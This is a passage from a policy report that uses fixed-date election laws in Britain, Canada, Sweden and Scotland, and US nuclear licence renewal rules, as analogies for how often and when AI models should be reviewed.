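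These views are compatible. The opposition had a legal veto throughout, but whether it used the veto depended on whether it could explain a refusal to voters. In 2019 Labour could say that it was preventing a chaotic departure from the European Union, an explanation with no equivalent in 2017. Its refusal delayed Johnson by about eight weeks, long enough for his opponents to get the law they wanted. Such a veto is least reliable in ordinary times, when a prime minister with a large poll lead is most likely to be acting opportunistically.

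Allen and Blick preferred to change what a prime minister gains from an early election. They took up a proposal by the constitutional lawyer Robert Blackburn that the election after an early one should stay on its original date. May's new term would then have ended in May 2020, when her existing one was due to end anyway. They concede that she might still have gone ahead, because she hoped for a majority of more than a hundred. But she would have been risking three years in office for a larger majority and no extra time. The idea dates back to at least 2010, when Allen's Political and Constitutional Reform Committee published its report *Fixed-term Parliaments Bill*, whose contents include "keeping the clock ticking" among the alternatives to a super-majority.

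### The scheduled review

Section 7 of the 2011 Act required the prime minister to set up a committee between 1 June and 30 November 2020 to examine how the Act had worked and, if appropriate, recommend its repeal or amendment. Most of the committee's members had to be MPs.

The review happened on time, but both main parties had already promised in their 2019 manifestos to get rid of the Act. The government published a draft repeal bill on 1 December 2020, within days of the committee's formation. The committee, which had 14 MPs and six peers, acknowledged that it had concentrated more on how to replace the Act than on how to amend it. Setting a date for the review ensured that it took place, but could not prevent the parties from deciding the Act's future beforehand.

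The Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act published its report on 24 March 2021. Its accompanying press notice, *Repealing the Fixed-term Parliaments Act* (2021), describes the Act as flawed and in need of major amendment if parliament kept it. The committee's chair, Lord McLoughlin, called the Act "a short-lived constitutional experiment" in the making. The UK Government's *Government response to the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliament Act Report* (2021) reprints the committee's detailed conclusions. The committee rejected two-thirds rules and found that the 14-day period after a no-confidence vote served no useful purpose. It also suggested that under any future law of this kind, MPs voting for an early election might name the date in the motion.

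Hazell and Russell (2021) argue in *FTPA Joint Committee lays down marker for the future* that the committee "ignored" the weight of its evidence in several key areas.

### The case for repeal

Ministers' main argument for repeal was the deadlock of autumn 2019, when Johnson's government could neither pass its main policy nor get an election to resolve the dispute. The committee was more cautious, calling the events of that year extreme and the Act only one cause of the trouble. It observed that any system that guarantees a government neither its legislation nor an election carries some risk of gridlock, and that whether fixed terms are worth that risk is a political judgement.

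The other complaint concerned votes of confidence. Before 2011 a prime minister could declare that defeat on a particular policy would trigger an election. Edward Heath did this in 1972 over the bill to join the European Communities, telling MPs that parliament could not sensibly continue if they rejected it. Major successfully used the same kind of threat against the Maastricht rebels in 1993. Norton calls this the prime minister's "nuclear option", rarely used but powerful because MPs who rebelled might lose their seats.

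Under the Act, a prime minister could no longer make a policy vote a matter of confidence that would trigger an election if lost, because only a motion in the exact statutory words could lead to one. In January 2019 the Commons rejected Theresa May's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, and the next day it voted to keep her government in office. The Act also limited the opposition's use of no-confidence motions. In December 2018 Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition, proposed a motion of no confidence in May personally, and the government refused to schedule a debate on it because the wording did not match the Act.

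Whether ending confidence votes on policy was a drawback depends on whether the government or MPs should have more bargaining power. Schleiter lists weaker bargaining power for weak governments among the effects of fixed and semi-fixed terms. An MP who wants to judge a bill on its merits, without the threat of an election, could reasonably see that as an improvement.

The government also quoted Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, who thought that being able to break a deadlock outweighed the "very limited advantage" a prime minister gets from choosing the election date. Schleiter and Belu's estimates make "very limited" hard to defend, even allowing for their small sample of elections.

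### Repeal, and the election of 2024

The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 repealed the 2011 Act on 24 March 2022 and revived the monarch's power to dissolve parliament "as if the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 had never been enacted". The only firm limit on timing is again the five-year maximum term. A minority of the joint committee had wanted the Commons to keep a vote on dissolution. The majority thought such a vote would matter only in a gridlocked parliament, where it could leave a government in office but unable to function.

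Section 3 of the new Act bars courts from questioning any use, or "purported" use, of the revived power, or from ruling on its limits. The Supreme Court had shown it was willing to intervene in a related matter in September 2019, when it held that Johnson had unlawfully suspended parliament. Most of the joint committee accepted the bar, reasoning that an early dissolution hands the decision to voters. The monarch may still refuse a request for dissolution in exceptional cases.

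Repeal also gave the sitting parliament more time. Under the 2011 Act, the next election was due on 2 May 2024. TheArticle's *Should Parliament be able to extend its life without debate?* (2022) points out that the new law let the same parliament run until 17 December 2024, with an election the following January, and that nothing like this had happened outside wartime. So MPs had used ordinary legislation in 2019 to bring an election forward and in 2022 to allow a later one. A writer in the New Statesman (2020) had anticipated the extension and thought a government would use the extra months only if it expected to lose and hoped its prospects would improve.

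Rishi Sunak, prime minister from October 2022, announced on 22 May 2024 that an election would be held on 4 July. His party was about 20 points behind in the polls. The election came nine weeks after the date the repealed Act would have set and about six months before the latest date he could have chosen. The Conservatives won 121 seats, the fewest in their history. Sunak had no good date to choose, so his defeat is little evidence of how much the restored power to choose the date would help a prime minister who was ahead.

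## Canada's fixed dates and the first ministers who set them aside

Canada's federal parliament fixed its election dates in 2007, four years before Britain's did, and the law is still in force. Unlike Britain's two-thirds rule, it gives nobody a veto over an early election. A Canadian prime minister who wants one asks the Governor General, the monarch's representative, and in practice gets it. Canada has held six federal elections since the law took effect, and prime ministers chose to hold three of them early.

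### What section 56.1 requires

Canada's fixed election dates began in the provinces. British Columbia passed the country's first fixed-date law in 2001 and held the first election under it in May 2005. In *Fixing Canada's Unfixed Election Dates*, Milner (2005) found that only a quarter of some 40 democracies left their dates unfixed. In Ontario, according to the public broadcaster TVO, Premier Dalton McGuinty's Liberals reasoned that premiers were already calling elections about every four years, so they might as well put the interval into law.

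Jean Chrétien had also caused a grievance by calling early elections in 1997 and 2000, although he had a majority both times. Parliamentum's *Remember, Remember the Fifth of November* (2022), a sceptical history of the Canadian laws, describes this as what the laws were supposed to prevent. When Stephen Harper's Conservative government introduced the federal bill in May 2006, Harper said that fixed dates "prevent governments from calling snap elections for short-term political advantage".

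The bill became section 56.1 of the *Canada Elections Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 2000). Subsection 56.1(2) requires each general election to be held on the third Monday of October in the fourth calendar year after the previous one, but subsection 56.1(1) leaves the Governor General's powers unchanged, including the power to dissolve Parliament.

That opening clause matters more than the date because it protects the Governor General's power to dissolve parliament. By convention the Governor General does so when the prime minister asks, so the clause also protects the prime minister's choice. The Governor General's office says the Governor General has "certain constitutional discretion" to refuse, but none has refused a prime minister a dissolution since 1926. Stoltz explains in *Fixed Date Elections, Parliamentary Dissolutions and the Court* that the clearest case for refusal is when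 a government falls just after an election and another party leader might be able to govern.

An early election also resets the schedule. Because the law counts calendar years and always sets the next election for October, the length of the new term depends on the month of the early election. A prime minister who wins in January has about four years and nine months before the next scheduled date, while one who wins in December has about three years and ten months.

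The law includes the opening clause because the constitution requires the consent of the federal parliament and every provincial legislature for any change to the Governor General's office. The University of Calgary's School of Public Policy calls that consent virtually impossible to get. All the provincial laws contain similar exceptions.

Canadians had considered tighter rules. In *Bill C-16*, a briefing for members of parliament, Robertson (2006) describes a 1972 proposal from a joint committee of both houses to allow an early election only if the government lost a confidence vote or the Commons itself asked for one. Two years earlier an MP, Doug Rowland, had introduced a bill to abolish the royal power of dissolution. The bill Harper put forward in 2004, as leader of the opposition, was looser and already left the Governor General free to dissolve parliament at any time.

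Robertson also warned that a government could avoid a fixed date by arranging its own defeat in the Commons. Canadian prime ministers have not needed to do this, since they can ask for an election.

### Harper's early election and the *Conacher* case

Harper was the first to request an early dissolution, on 7 September 2008. The election took place on 14 October, a year before the first date his own law had set. He led a minority government that had lasted more than two and a half years and survived several confidence votes. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed eight days after his request. An election in October 2009 would have followed a recession, though that does not prove Harper foresaw one.

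Duff Conacher and Democracy Watch, the campaign group he led, took the prime minister to court. They argued that section 56.1 barred a prime minister from requesting an early election unless the Commons had voted no confidence. They also argued that passing the section had created a constitutional convention to the same effect, and that the early election had infringed citizens' right under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms to take part in fair elections.

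The government's lawyers replied that the section created only a "statutory expectation" and had never bound the prime minister. They then had to explain why parliament had written that elections "must" take place on the scheduled date. Justice Michel Shore of the Federal Court accepted in *Conacher v. Canada (Prime Minister)* (2009) that the word "must" was a problem but still ruled for the government.

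Even Conacher agreed that an election could properly follow a lost confidence vote, yet section 56.1 does not mention confidence votes. To rule in his favour, Shore would have had to read two unwritten clauses into the section, one binding the prime minister to the date and the other releasing him after a lost confidence vote. A court would then have had to decide what counted as a lost confidence vote. A defeat usually counts if the bill is important but not if it is minor, and the prime minister often judges which it is. Shore did not want judges to take over that decision.

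Shore also found the parliamentary debates ambiguous. Harper had told the Commons that the law would set elections every four years, but Rob Nicholson, the minister responsible for the bill, had told a committee that it left the prime minister's prerogatives "in no way diminished". Shore rejected the Charter argument too. Prime ministers had been free to choose the date of every federal election since April 1982, so the argument would have made all of those elections unfair.

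The argument about convention was more relevant to how such laws might work in practice. A constitutional convention is an unwritten rule that office holders treat as binding but courts will not enforce. To decide whether one exists, Canadian courts ask what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. Conacher pointed to party leaders' support for the bill and to premiers who had kept to their provinces' fixed dates. Shore held that only the conduct of the prime minister and the Governor General counted, since nobody else can bring about a dissolution. Neither had accepted any new limit, and the one federal precedent was Harper's own early election.

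Conacher also argued that politicians can create a convention immediately by agreeing to it. He cited the Imperial Conference of 1930, where governments agreed that British ministers would stop advising the monarch on appointing governors to the dominions. Shore doubted that an agreement could create a convention within one country, where politicians cannot bind their successors, and he found no clear agreement in any case.

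Under this test, the first prime minister to face the new law had unusual influence over its later effect. If Harper had waited until October 2009 and his successors had also kept to their dates, a convention might have developed. Instead, he set a precedent against it by calling an early election. Shore concluded that the remedy for an early election was "the count of the ballot box".

In *Conacher v. Canada (Prime Minister)* (2010), the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Justice David Stratas wrote that if parliament had meant to stop prime ministers from requesting early elections, it would have said so explicitly. Under Conacher's reading, a prime minister could not ask for an election even in "dire need". Conacher's side objected that the government's reading made the section meaningless. Stratas answered that the section expresses parliament's will, which the Governor General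 may weigh along with the prime minister's advice and anything else relevant. The court declined to say whether an explicit ban would be constitutional, so it remains unclear whether Canada could bind its prime ministers without amending the constitution.

A reviewer's power over early AI reviews could end up much like the Governor General's power over elections. The reviewer would formally decide when to hold an early review, but if it always agreed to a developer's request, the developer would in effect choose the date.

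Stoltz mentions a suggested reading of section 56.1 under which the election of 19 October 2009 remained compulsory even though Canadians had voted a year earlier. On this reading, the section would have set election dates by the calendar regardless of any early election, and Harper would have gained only twelve months. Stoltz rejects this reading because it is hard to believe that parliament wanted a second election a year after the first, even if the first had produced a majority.

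According to Stoltz, the law did shorten the maximum term, from the five years the constitution allows to roughly four under section 56.1, so a prime minister who is behind in the polls has less time to wait for a recovery. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce even this limit, though Stoltz suggests that judges could refuse to recognise laws passed by a parliament that had sat beyond its term.

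### Six federal elections

The table shows the seats the governing party won at the listed election and at the one before it. The House of Commons grew from 308 seats to 338 in 2015 and to 343 in 2025.

| Election | How it came about | Scheduled date it replaced | Governing party | Seats before | Seats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2008 | Early by choice (Harper) | 19 October 2009 | Conservative | 124 | 143 |
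| 2 May 2011 | Lost confidence vote | 15 October 2012 | Conservative | 143 | 166 |
| 19 October 2015 | On schedule | None | Conservative | 166 | 99 |
| 21 October 2019 | On schedule | None | Liberal | 184 | 157 |
| 20 September 2021 | Early by choice (Justin Trudeau) | 16 October 2023 | Liberal | 157 | 160 |
| 28 April 2025 | Early by choice (Mark Carney) | 20 October 2025 | Liberal | 160 | 169 |

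There was no further federal election up to December 2026, and the next scheduled date is 15 October 2029.

The governing party gained seats in every early election and lost seats in both scheduled ones. The choice of date may not explain this difference, because both scheduled elections ended majority governments, which had more seats to lose than the minority governments that all the early elections ended. The largest gain, 23 seats, came in 2011, when the opposition forced the election.

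The 2025 case is also hard to classify. Carney asked for the election nine days after becoming prime minister, as Anthony Eden had in 1955. The Liberals had just recovered from a very large deficit in the polls, so it was a good time for them to hold an election. But the main opposition parties had also said they would bring the government down when parliament returned, so Carney's request may have brought the election forward by only a few weeks. Holding the election six months ahead of schedule postponed the next scheduled date by four years.

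*What Happened to Fixed-Date Elections?* (2020), an Oxford University Press commentary for students, suggested that Canada may have fixed dates when one party has a majority and is unlikely to see four-year terms otherwise. The two federal elections since then fit that pattern. It also notes that this was largely true before 2007. If so, the law deserves little credit for the pattern. The law also did not stop prime ministers from threatening an election to get their way. In October 2020, Trudeau said he would treat a vote on creating a committee to investigate his government's spending as a matter of confidence.

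### Eight provinces before and after their laws

Six federal elections are too few to measure the effect of a law, but the provinces have held more. In the main study, published in 2019, Canadian political scientists Stephen White and Christopher Alcantara examined 37 years of election results in eight provinces. They compared about 54 elections from before each province fixed its dates with 18 from afterwards. They left out Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time, and Quebec, which had not yet held an election on a date set by its law.

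They first asked whether the economy helped predict when elections happened. For every month in each province, they measured how unemployment and consumer prices had changed over the previous three and six months. Before the laws, these trends were related to the timing of elections. Afterwards the relationship was weak, as it should be if premiers had stopped timing elections to their advantage.

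Other research supports the first half of that comparison. *Opportunism and Election Timing by Canadian Provincial and Federal Governments* (Dickson, Farnworth and Zhang, 2013) used monthly data from 1976 to 2008 and found that provincial governments were more likely to call elections when unemployment was low and when it was about to rise. Federal elections were also more likely when unemployment was low, and the effect was stronger than in the provinces. The paper also found that unemployment in the United States was lower before Canadian federal elections, though not before American ones. Canadian governments have little influence over American unemployment, so this pattern suggests that they waited for good conditions rather than creating them.

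White and Alcantara's result is also useful, though only indirect, evidence against displacement. If premiers who had lost control of the date had begun to stimulate the economy before scheduled elections, the economy should have improved in the months beforehand, and the link between an improving economy and an approaching election should have stayed strong or grown stronger. White and Alcantara saw no such pattern. However, a premier could still win votes with well-timed tax cuts or grants that did not move the unemployment rate, and with 18 elections a modest effect would be easy to miss.

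They then examined how governing parties performed. According to the summary in Daoust and Péloquin-Skulski's *What are the consequences of snap elections on citizens’ voting behavior?* (2020), provincial governments seemed to benefit from calling early elections but still lost ground compared with the previous election. Both findings can be true if most governments lose support in office and those that choose their election date lose less. White and Alcantara themselves concluded, as quoted by Oxford University Press, that the laws constrained governments and "eliminated a distinctive incumbent advantage".

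The age of the governments is an alternative explanation. Fixed dates tend to appeal to parties that have spent years in opposition, and in the first six provinces to pass these laws, another party had governed for between seven and 16 years beforehand. New governments are often more popular than old ones, which could affect election results whatever the law required. White and Alcantara therefore controlled for how long the governing party had been in power. Parties with longer tenures did somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant, and adding the control made little difference to the main result. The researchers also checked that a few unusual elections were not driving the findings.

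Those checks are sensible, but they cannot do much to make up for the small sample. White and Alcantara treated the observations as independent and did not adjust for similarities within each province. They argue that such an adjustment would be appropriate only if they had sampled by province or if the law had been assigned by province. A sceptic could answer that each law did apply to a whole province at once, which would leave eight cases rather than 72 and make the estimates less certain than they look. All the elections under the laws also took place between 2005 and 2016, so a general change in how Canadians treat their governments could be mistaken for an effect of fixed dates.

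The study also covers years when premiers were still mostly obeying the laws. Only two of the 18 later elections were called early, both in the spring of 2015. It omits Ontario's elections of 1987 and 2014, which ended minority governments, so its findings apply mostly to premiers with majorities. The study may be fairly good evidence of what happens when premiers keep to the date, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they will.

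### Premiers who went early

Parliamentum counts twelve early elections between August 2008 and August 2021 in Canadian jurisdictions that already had a fixed-date law. Two were federal. The table lists the provincial ones and three more from 2023 to 2025.

| Election | Premier | Government when called | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 2014 | Pauline Marois | Minority | Lost office |
| Ontario, 2014 | Kathleen Wynne | Minority | Majority |
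| Alberta, 2015 | Jim Prentice | Majority | Lost office |
| Prince Edward Island, 2015 | Wade MacLauchlan | Majority | Majority |
| Prince Edward Island, 2019 | Wade MacLauchlan | Majority | Lost office |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, 2019 | Dwight Ball | Majority | Minority |
| Manitoba, 2019 | Brian Pallister | Majority | Majority |
| New Brunswick, 2020 | Blaine Higgs | Minority | Majority |
| British Columbia, 2020 | John Horgan | Minority | Majority |
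| Newfoundland and Labrador, 2021 | Andrew Furey | Minority | Majority |
| Prince Edward Island, 2023 | Dennis King | Majority | Majority |
| Nova Scotia, 2024 | Tim Houston | Majority | Majority |
| Ontario, 2025 | Doug Ford | Majority | Majority |

Not all of these early elections were free choices. Wynne asked for an election after the party whose support kept her in office said it would vote against her budget. Newfoundland and Labrador's law contains an event trigger, which requires a premier who takes over between elections to call one within twelve months. Furey became premier in August 2020, so he could choose the month within that period but could not wait for the scheduled date.

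Nine of the 13 governments won a majority, which shows that governments usually survive breaking with the scheduled date. We cannot tell from this how they would have done on that date.

The most striking success was the 2020 election in British Columbia, the province that had introduced fixed election dates to Canada. Horgan's New Democrats had won 41 of the 87 seats in 2017 and governed with Green Party support. With his government popular during the first year of the pandemic, Horgan called an election for October 2020, a year ahead of schedule, and won a majority of 57 seats. Because he had led a minority government, the case does not directly contradict White and Alcantara, who studied mostly majority governments.

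Ontario's election of February 2025 is closer to the cases they studied. Ford had a large majority and more than a year left before the scheduled date in June 2026. He said he needed a new mandate to deal with American tariffs. He won 80 seats, three fewer than in 2022, but he gained time, because the new legislature can sit until March 2030.

### Does an early call cost votes?

A law with no legal force might still restrain a premier by making an early election look bad. When a date is scheduled, critics don't have to argue that an election is too soon. They can point out that the premier has ignored the law, perhaps one the premier voted for. This criticism adds to the doubt that, according to Smith, any early call raises about what the government expects to happen next. How much the law restrains a premier depends on how many votes are lost to the embarrassment.

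The best-known Canadian estimate of how much voters punish a prime minister for calling an early election is small. Blais, Gidengil and colleagues (2004), in *Do (Some) Canadian Voters Punish a Prime Minister*, used surveys from the November 2000 election, which Chrétien called when he was well ahead in the polls and his main opponents had just chosen a new leader. About 10% of respondents said they were very angry about the early election. Another 30% were somewhat angry at the start of the campaign, but this soon fell to about 20%.

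Being very angry about the early election reduced the chance of voting for Chrétien's Liberals by nine percentage points, and being somewhat angry reduced it by four. Blais and colleagues estimate that the party lost about one percentage point overall. The loss was small partly because the anger was concentrated among supporters of other parties, who were unlikely to vote Liberal anyway. Many people who paid little attention to politics either had not noticed that the election was early or did not mind.

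Voters were much angrier when Jean Charest called an early election in Quebec in 2008, their seventh in about four years, counting federal and municipal elections. Daoust and Péloquin-Skulski analysed two surveys, one in which slightly more than 60% of respondents were somewhat or very angry, and another in which nearly 80% thought the election a bad idea. Those with the strongest objections were 11 to 14 points less likely to support Charest's party, after allowing for the party they usually supported, their view of the economy and their position on Quebec's independence. Charest, who had led a minority government, still won a majority.

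Experiments support the same conclusion. *Voter Reactions to Incumbent Opportunism* (Schleiter and Tavits, 2018) reports four survey experiments that varied what respondents learned about an election's timing. Opportunistic timing lowered support for the government, partly because respondents thought it unfair and partly because it made them worry about what was coming. But Daoust and Péloquin-Skulski, describing these results, note that a strong economy mattered more. The penalty is therefore least likely to deter a government when the economy is strong, which is when it is most tempted to call an early election.

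A penalty of about one point is also too small to cancel the benefit of good timing. The Western European estimate of that benefit is roughly two points, with any such penalty already subtracted.

But neither Chrétien nor Charest broke a fixed-date law, because Canada had no federal one in 2000 and Quebec had none until 2013. Voters may be harsher when a leader ignores a date that parliament has set. The defeats in Alberta in 2015 and Prince Edward Island in 2019 are consistent with that, but too much else was happening in those elections to establish it. Nobody seems to have measured how much a fixed-date law adds to voters' anger over an early election.

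If the effect exists, it should be strongest while people still expect leaders to obey fixed-date laws, and Nova Scotia's experience suggests that this expectation does not last. Stephen McNeil introduced a fixed-date bill there in 2007 as an opposition member. In April 2015, Prince Edward Island and Alberta called early elections on consecutive days, and the next day McNeil, by then premier, dropped the idea. He said his government was not in the business of passing laws that people did not follow.

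His successor, Iain Rankin, could have waited another year but called an election in 2021 and lost to Tim Houston. Houston's first bill set fixed election dates, starting in July 2025. He told the legislature that governments sometimes call elections because they are "high in the polls" or know that something bad is coming. But he called an election for November 2024, increased his majority, and repealed the law the following March, before the province had held any election on schedule.

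Ontario Premier Doug Ford called the province's 2005 fixed-date election law a "fake law" after winning an early election, according to *Fixed election dates in Canada have backfired* in Calgary's Business. His government abolished the law in November 2025.

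## Early decisions that leave the next date unchanged: Sweden, Scotland and reactor licences

An early election to the British or Canadian parliament starts a new term. Sweden and Scotland also allow early elections, but the new parliament normally serves only the rest of the old term, so the date of the next scheduled election doesn't change.

### Sweden

Swedes elect their parliament, the Riksdag, every four years on the second Sunday in September. Chapter 3 of *The Instrument of Government of Sweden*, reproduced by Legislationline, lets the government call an extraordinary election "between ordinary elections" (Article 11) and makes every election valid only until the Riksdag elected next convenes (Article 10). An extraordinary election does not move the next ordinary one, so a government that won an extraordinary election in March 2028 would still face voters in September 2030.

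The Swedish government can call an extraordinary election without anyone's permission. But according to *SWEDEN*, a set of extracts from the constitution, it must wait until three months after a new Riksdag first meets, and a caretaker government cannot call one at all. The extracts also require an extraordinary election within three months if the Riksdag rejects the Speaker's proposal for prime minister four times, unless an ordinary election is due by then.

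No Swedish government has held an extraordinary election since this constitution took effect in 1975. Stefan Löfven came close twice. In December 2014 the Riksdag voted down his minority government's first budget, and he announced an election for the following March. The three-month bar prevented him from formally calling it until 29 December, and two days before that he reached an agreement with four opposition parties and cancelled the plan. In June 2021 he lost a confidence vote and had a week to choose between resigning and calling an election. He resigned, noting that the ordinary election was only about a year away, and the Riksdag re-elected him nine days later. An early election could have given him only one more year, whereas a Canadian prime minister in his position could have hoped for about four.

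Sweden's last early election, in June 1958, shows why a government might want one anyway. One chamber of the Riksdag had rejected a pension scheme proposed by Tage Erlander's Social Democrats, so Erlander dissolved that chamber, and his party gained five seats in the election. The constitution of the time also left the next ordinary election in place, but by the time it was held in September 1960, the pension scheme had become law by a single vote.

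### Scotland

Section 2 of the Scotland Act 1998 sets the poll for the first Thursday in May in the fifth calendar year after the previous *ordinary* election. Because the count runs from the last ordinary election, an early election does not restart it, as it would under the British and Canadian laws.

Scotland holds an extraordinary parliamentary election if two-thirds of all members of the Scottish Parliament (86 of 129) vote to dissolve it, or if the parliament fails to nominate a first minister within 28 days. An extraordinary election held in the six months before an ordinary election replaces it, but the next ordinary election after that still takes place in its original year.

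Scotland last voted in May 2026, and its next ordinary election is due on 1 May 2031. An extraordinary election in June 2028 would leave that date in place, so its winner would serve less than three years. An extraordinary election in December 2030 would replace the May 2031 election, and its winner would serve until May 2036, about five years and five months. The following election would have been due in May 2036 anyway, so the early vote would not postpone it.

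That six-month window still gives a first minister some room for opportunism, since choosing a favourable month within it loses no time in office. A governing party with a majority would not need two-thirds of the votes, because its first minister could resign and its members could then refuse to nominate a successor for 28 days.

Nobody has tried this, and all seven Scottish elections since 1999 have been ordinary ones. When Humza Yousaf resigned in 2024, facing a confidence vote he might have lost, the parliament nominated John Swinney to replace him well within the 28 days. Legislators have moved the date, however, postponing the elections due in 2015 and 2020 by a year each to keep them away from British general elections. The Presiding Officer can also move an ordinary election slightly, but this doesn't let the government choose the date, because the Presiding Officer is the parliament's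 neutral chair. The *Scottish Elections (Representation and Reform) Act 2025* changed the limits on this power from a month either way to four weeks earlier or eight weeks later.

### Why early elections are rare there

This record fits the idea that early elections are less appealing when they bring no extra time in office. But there are few cases, and there are several other possible explanations. Scotland's two-thirds rule alone could explain its record. Both countries use proportional voting, so a lead of a few points doesn't bring the large gain in seats that British prime ministers could hope for. Their governments are often coalitions or minorities, whose partners may have reason to resist an election. Swedish terms also lasted only three years until 1994, so there was less time to gain.

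Denmark also has proportional voting and mostly minority governments, but its prime minister can call an election at any time, and each election starts a new term of up to four years. Denmark held 17 general elections from 1975 to 2022, when four-year terms would have required 12 or 13. Proportional voting and minority governments evidently do not prevent early elections on their own. That makes it more plausible that Swedish governments, which can call an early election without anyone's consent, rarely do so partly because it would not start a new term. However, this compares only two countries, and Danish politicians have long treated early elections as normal.

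### When a reactor operator can renew its licence

American nuclear reactor licences are a closer match to scheduled reauthorisation, because each expires on a set date unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) renews it. A first licence lasts up to 40 years. The NRC has extended the licences of nearly all operating plants to 60 years, and several to 80.

Part 54 of the NRC's regulations governs renewal, and section 2.109 covers what happens while the NRC is deciding. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains the current limit on early applications, and NRC's *Issuance of a renewed license* gives the rules on length. Together they work as follows:

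- An operator may apply no more than 20 years before its current licence expires.
- The new licence replaces the old one immediately. It lasts for the years left on the old licence plus up to 20 more.
- No renewed licence may last longer than 40 years in total.
- If the operator files a sufficient application at least five years before expiry, the old licence stays in force until the NRC makes its final decision.

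Seabrook, a reactor in New Hampshire, had a licence until March 2030. Its operator, NextEra, applied for renewal in 2010, within months of the first day allowed. The NRC renewed the licence in March 2019, when it had 11 years left, so the new one lasts 31 years and expires in March 2050. The table compares this with two other possible renewal dates.

| Renewal granted | Years left on the old licence | Years added | Length of the new licence | New expiry |
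|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 (illustration) | 18 | 20 | 38 | March 2050 |
| March 2019 (actual) | 11 | 20 | 31 | March 2050 |
| March 2029 (illustration) | 1 | 20 | 21 | March 2050 |

Applying early therefore gained Seabrook no extra time. A full 40-year term starting in 2019 would have lasted until 2059.

An operator that renews too early can lose time. The licence for Catawba 2, a reactor in South Carolina, ran until February 2026, and its operator got an exemption to apply for renewal more than 20 years before that date. When the NRC renewed the licence in December 2003, just over 22 years remained. Adding 20 more would have exceeded the 40-year limit, so the new licence expires in December 2043 instead of February 2046.

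### What an early application earns

After an early election, a Swedish government must still face the ordinary election, whereas Seabrook's operator passed its early renewal review in 2019 and does not need another to keep the reactor running after 2030. The expiry date is the same whenever an operator applies, but the operator has some choice over how old the reactor is when the NRC examines it.

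In 2010 Raymond Shadis and Mary Lampert, acting for several local and anti-nuclear groups, objected to this and asked the NRC to accept no application more than ten years before a licence expires. The NRC's *Filing a Renewed License Application* (2012) sets out their arguments and its reasons for refusing. They described a "bathtub curve", in which components fail often when new and again when old, but seldom in between. On that pattern, an operator that applies halfway through its licence is judged when the early defects are gone and problems of age have barely begun to appear. They also complained that a hearing held 20 years ahead shuts out people who will live near the plant later.

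The NRC replied that 20 years of operation reveals a lot about how a plant is ageing. It also said that operators need an early answer because a replacement power station can take 10 to 14 years to build. Operators with renewed licences must run programmes that detect and correct ageing, so the decision does not depend on prediction alone. The NRC said that current residents could represent the interests of later residents at the hearing, and that later residents could ask it to modify or revoke the licence. It found no convincing evidence that the bathtub curve applied to nuclear plants.

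Early applications were already common. Of the 61 reactors with renewed licences when the campaigners filed their petition, the operators of 43 had applied more than ten years before expiry. The NRC had also exempted nine reactors from the 20-year limit.

The need to plan a replacement is a good reason to let power station operators apply early, but a much weaker one for AI models, which developers replace far more often. The NRC's answer on ageing is reasonable, but it depends on inspections after renewal. The campaigners' main point does not depend on the bathtub curve, because a reviewer knows more about how a plant has aged after 35 years than after 20. For a frontier model the equivalent gap might be months, during which users could find new ways around its safeguards. An early review that replaced the scheduled one would miss these, even if the next expiry date stayed fixed.

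An early refusal costs the operator little, since the old licence keeps its remaining years and the operator can apply again.

### When the regulator is slow

If an operator applied on time but the NRC has not decided by the expiry date, section 2.109 keeps the old licence in force until the NRC decides. The operator does not have to shut down because the NRC has not finished its work.

Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, had a licence until 28 September 2013. Its operator, Entergy, applied for renewal in April 2007, more than six years ahead. New York State and environmental groups contested the application, and the NRC did not renew the licence until September 2018. The reactor could keep operating while the application was pending, nearly five years past the original expiry date. Entergy would have had those years even if the NRC had eventually refused. A late approval does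 not push back the next expiry date, because the added years run from the old one.

If an operator applies on time, the continuation rule extends its permission past the expiry date until the regulator acts. The operator then has less reason to answer questions quickly, especially if it expects a refusal. AI developers would have the same incentive to delay reviews if a pending application were enough to keep a model in use.

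The five-year condition limits this, because it gives the NRC time to decide before the licence expires. But the NRC can waive the condition. It agreed in advance to treat an application for the Diablo Canyon plant in California as timely, and the operator filed in November 2023, only a year before the first reactor's licence was due to expire.

Faster reviews would reduce the need for the continuation rule. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that the NRC reviewed the Hatch and Robinson plants in 12 months or less and aims to finish others within a year. If an operator applies five years before its licence expires, a one-year review ends with four years left on the licence.

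### Longer licences and earlier applications

American policy has been moving towards longer gaps between reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider how long renewed licences last. That July the NRC extended its certifications of reactor designs from 15 years to 40. A year later it proposed to let operators renew for up to 40 years at a time and to remove the 20-year limit on early applications, so that they could apply at any point in their current period of operation. The proposal would keep the continuation rule unchanged.

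The start date of a renewed licence would also change. American law limits a licence to 40 years, so the NRC could not add 40 years to the time left on the old one, and the new licence would begin when the old one ended. If a reactor's first licence ran from 2030 to 2070, its operator could apply in 2031 and, if approved, have permission to run it until 2110. After about a year of operation, the NRC would have judged how to manage the reactor in old age.

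The NRC argues that decades of experience across the industry can make up for a short record at one plant. It has found no fundamental gaps in the understanding of ageing that operators could not deal with, and operators would have to update a renewed licence before it took effect. It accepts that new designs may lack a full record, and would expect applicants to explain how they would handle the uncertainty. In 1991 it defended the 20-year limit on renewal as "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what was known about ageing. The new proposal relies more on routine oversight for that reassessment.

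Early site permits, which approve a location before a company applies to build there, currently last up to 20 years. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would let holders keep a permit indefinitely and decide for themselves when an update would be "advantageous". Information that can go out of date, such as earthquake and population data, would still need updating after 20 years before a company could rely on it to build.

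The comment period on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026. Nuclear News expected a final rule in December, while the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave the date as 26 February 2027. The existing 20-year limits apply until a final rule takes effect.

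## Review dates in American state law and European Union rules

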